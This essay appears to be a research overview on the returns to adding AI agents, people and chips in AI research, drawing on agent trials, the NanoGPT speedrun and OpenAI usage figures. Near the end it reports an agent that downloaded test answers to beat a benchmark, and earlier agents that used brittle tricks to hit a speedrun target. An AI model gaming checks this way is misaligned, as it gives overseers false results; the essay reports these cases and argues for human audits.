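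A better model helped far more than a larger team. Eight agents based on Gemini 3.1 scored 71.7 after three hours, about the same as eight agents based on Gemini 3.0 scored after 24 hours. The newer model therefore needed about one-eighth of the compute to reach that score.

In the first of two further trials, eight agents started every attempt from scratch, without seeing any earlier solution, even their own. After 72 hours they scored 65.2, barely more than the 63.5 of a single agent that could build on its own work. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the loss came from not sharing with others.

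In the second trial, the agents measured their own progress instead of submitting solutions to a fixed, hidden test. Their score was about 57 after 24 hours and no higher after 72, even though they still had eight chips. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise. Some solutions looked good because of a lucky split of the data or a bug in the scoring code, and the agents then built on them.

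### Duplicated ideas, shared results and separate roles

Running more experiments at once can also make an agent less productive. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five published AI papers, removed the new method from each paper's code and asked an agent based on GPT-5 to improve on the older methods that remained. On a scale where 1 means matching the original paper, the agent averaged 0.39 normally and 0.13 when it had a tool for launching several training jobs in parallel. In one case, it started three jobs, saw empty logs and canceled all three after 52 minutes because it assumed they had failed.

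This trial gave one agent more jobs to run on a single shared chip and did not test adding more agents. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may manage parallel jobs better. Each task also seems to have had only one parallel run, compared with three ordinary runs. But the result shows that being able to start more experiments does little for a researcher who can't keep track of them.

Garikaparthi and colleagues also found that separate runs kept producing the same idea. When the task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones, more than 20 runs produced methods with different names but the same basic recipe. Copies of one model can therefore cover far fewer ideas than researchers who choose at random.

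One remedy is to give the copies different roles. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents speed up kernels, the small programs that perform a model's calculations on a chip. They compared three setups: agents that worked separately, agents that shared their findings, and agents that shared findings and had different research roles. The setups can be compared on three tasks for the weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and four for the stronger one, GPT-6 Astra.

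Sharing alone produced faster kernels in five of the seven cases but slower ones in the other two, by 13% and 31%, both with the weaker model. Sharing with separate roles gave the best result in all seven, with kernels that took 2% to 28% less time than those of agents working separately. The consistency is encouraging, but Zhou, Song and colleagues didn't repeat the runs or give each setup the same amount of compute, so some of the differences may come from luck or extra compute.

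### The price of a further 1%

None of these trials compares the cost of adding an agent with the cost of adding a person. The NanoGPT speedrun allows a rough comparison. In this public contest, participants race to train a small language model to a fixed level of error on eight chips. They cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to less than two minutes in April 2026.

Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their improvements had taken about 140 hours of work and had increased speed by 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours for each 1%. When estimates for other people's improvements are included, the figure is around 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The work needed for each 1% seems to have stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although one would expect improvements to get harder to find. This estimate is rough because it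 relies on memory and on a language model's guesses about how long each change took. It also leaves out the work behind published ideas that contributors borrowed.

Compute was not the main constraint for these people, as one would expect when a trial takes two minutes. Each of the two had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records, and one said that they were short of ideas instead.

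Agents based on six models then tried to beat the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for tokens and chips. Repeated tests confirmed a speedup of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. At $2,500 per 1% speedup, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

On small budgets, the agents still achieved more per dollar than people, up to about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and about $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These limits depend heavily on how much human work costs. If people could deliver a 1% improvement for $1,000, both limits would fall below $200. If it took them $10,000, the limits would rise to about $14,400 and $9,400.

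The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about half of the agents' speedup. Some of the rest came from brittle tricks, such as freezing part of the network just before the model reached the target error. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, most of which varied the same few settings.

Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that this pattern is general. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all, so spending on them brings large gains at first and then very little. Running a second copy of the agent adds little, because it will mostly find the same improvements as the first. Returns on spending on people fall more slowly because people can still find kinds of improvements that the agent misses.

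The limits will change as models improve. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November 2026 OpenAI's agents could complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to inference. A company with such agents gains far more labor for some parts of research than for others.

### Agents and experiments compete for chips

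AI agents need chips to run as well as to do experiments, while human researchers need them only for experiments. According to the July 2026 statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that median token use by agents in the company's research department rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimates the growth in dollars, and doubling every month would multiply use by 64 in six months.

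The 100-fold increase doesn't reveal how large the share had become, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough estimate of the cost. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices that customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000. The average must therefore have been at least

0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000 = $940

For every 1,000 researchers, this comes to about $340 million a year, or 0.7% of the $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to spend on compute in 2026. The actual cost may be lower, since customer prices presumably include a profit. But the spending would be a larger share of research compute alone, because the $50 billion also pays for serving customers. If the compute budget stayed the same, five more monthly doublings would raise the share of the $50 billion from 0.7% to 22%. By November, some researchers were using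 up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen.

At some point, more agents would slow research down. Suppose that agents do all the research labor, that labor and experiments matter equally, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. If agents use a share s of the chips, research output is proportional to

√(s × (1 − s))

Output is highest when agents use half the chips. It is 20% of the maximum when they use 1%, and 60% when they use either 10% or 90%. In reality, people still do much of the work, so the best share for agents is lower than half. But the example shows why a company might rationally give agents far more chips than they use now, even if that means running fewer experiments.

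Agents also increase the demand for experiments. In most of the NanoGPT runs, chips for experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, or roughly $2 to $9 for every dollar spent on the agent. The agents always had 32 chips available and probably used them wastefully. Better agents might run fewer trials, but a company that adds many agents will still need to decide whose experiments run first.

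Researchers at OpenAI seem to have had experiments waiting for chips. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. If that is typical, using a chip to run an agent displaces an experiment that a researcher wanted to run.

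OpenAI also reports 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor in its research organization. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's compute had also grown significantly, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from more labor and how much from more chips. An agent's workday is also not equivalent to a person's, because people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

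### Quick checks, large runs and human teams

Most of these trials used tasks that a computer could check quickly. A standard trial at Hugging Face takes a day and a half, in which an agent could complete 432 five-minute training runs one after another. A near-frontier experiment may take weeks and require thousands of chips. Agents can help prepare it, find bugs and watch for failures, but having more agents wait for the result does not make it arrive sooner.

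Large groups of AI agents can go far in mathematics, where compute for experiments is not a constraint. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It took another 17 hours to formalize the proof and check it by computer. No equivalent check exists for the claim that a new architecture will work in a model a thousand times larger than any tested so far. In Gusev and Bernal Neira's own projects, agents produced results faster than the two researchers could review them, so human attention became the scarce input.

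A quick check is useful only if agents can't cheat on it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran their system on 20 research tasks and found that it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems in five of the 11. In one, the agent had downloaded the test answers and looked them up. A company that relied on such scores would need people to audit them or risk using scarce chips to scale up a false result.

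These trials are an imperfect guide to human teams because they can either overstate or understate the benefit of adding people. Agents don't need months of training, and thousands of them can coordinate within an afternoon, but people are less likely than copies of one model to have the same idea.

The limits that come from the task are more likely to apply to both people and agents. Both need a reliable way to compare results, and neither can build on a result until the experiment finishes. The AIRA2 trials suggest that additional researchers help much more when they bring additional compute, but each agent in those trials had a dedicated chip. The closest test of labor alone would add agents while keeping the total number of chips fixed, including those that run the agents, and would test their improvements in a model much larger than the ones they experimented on.
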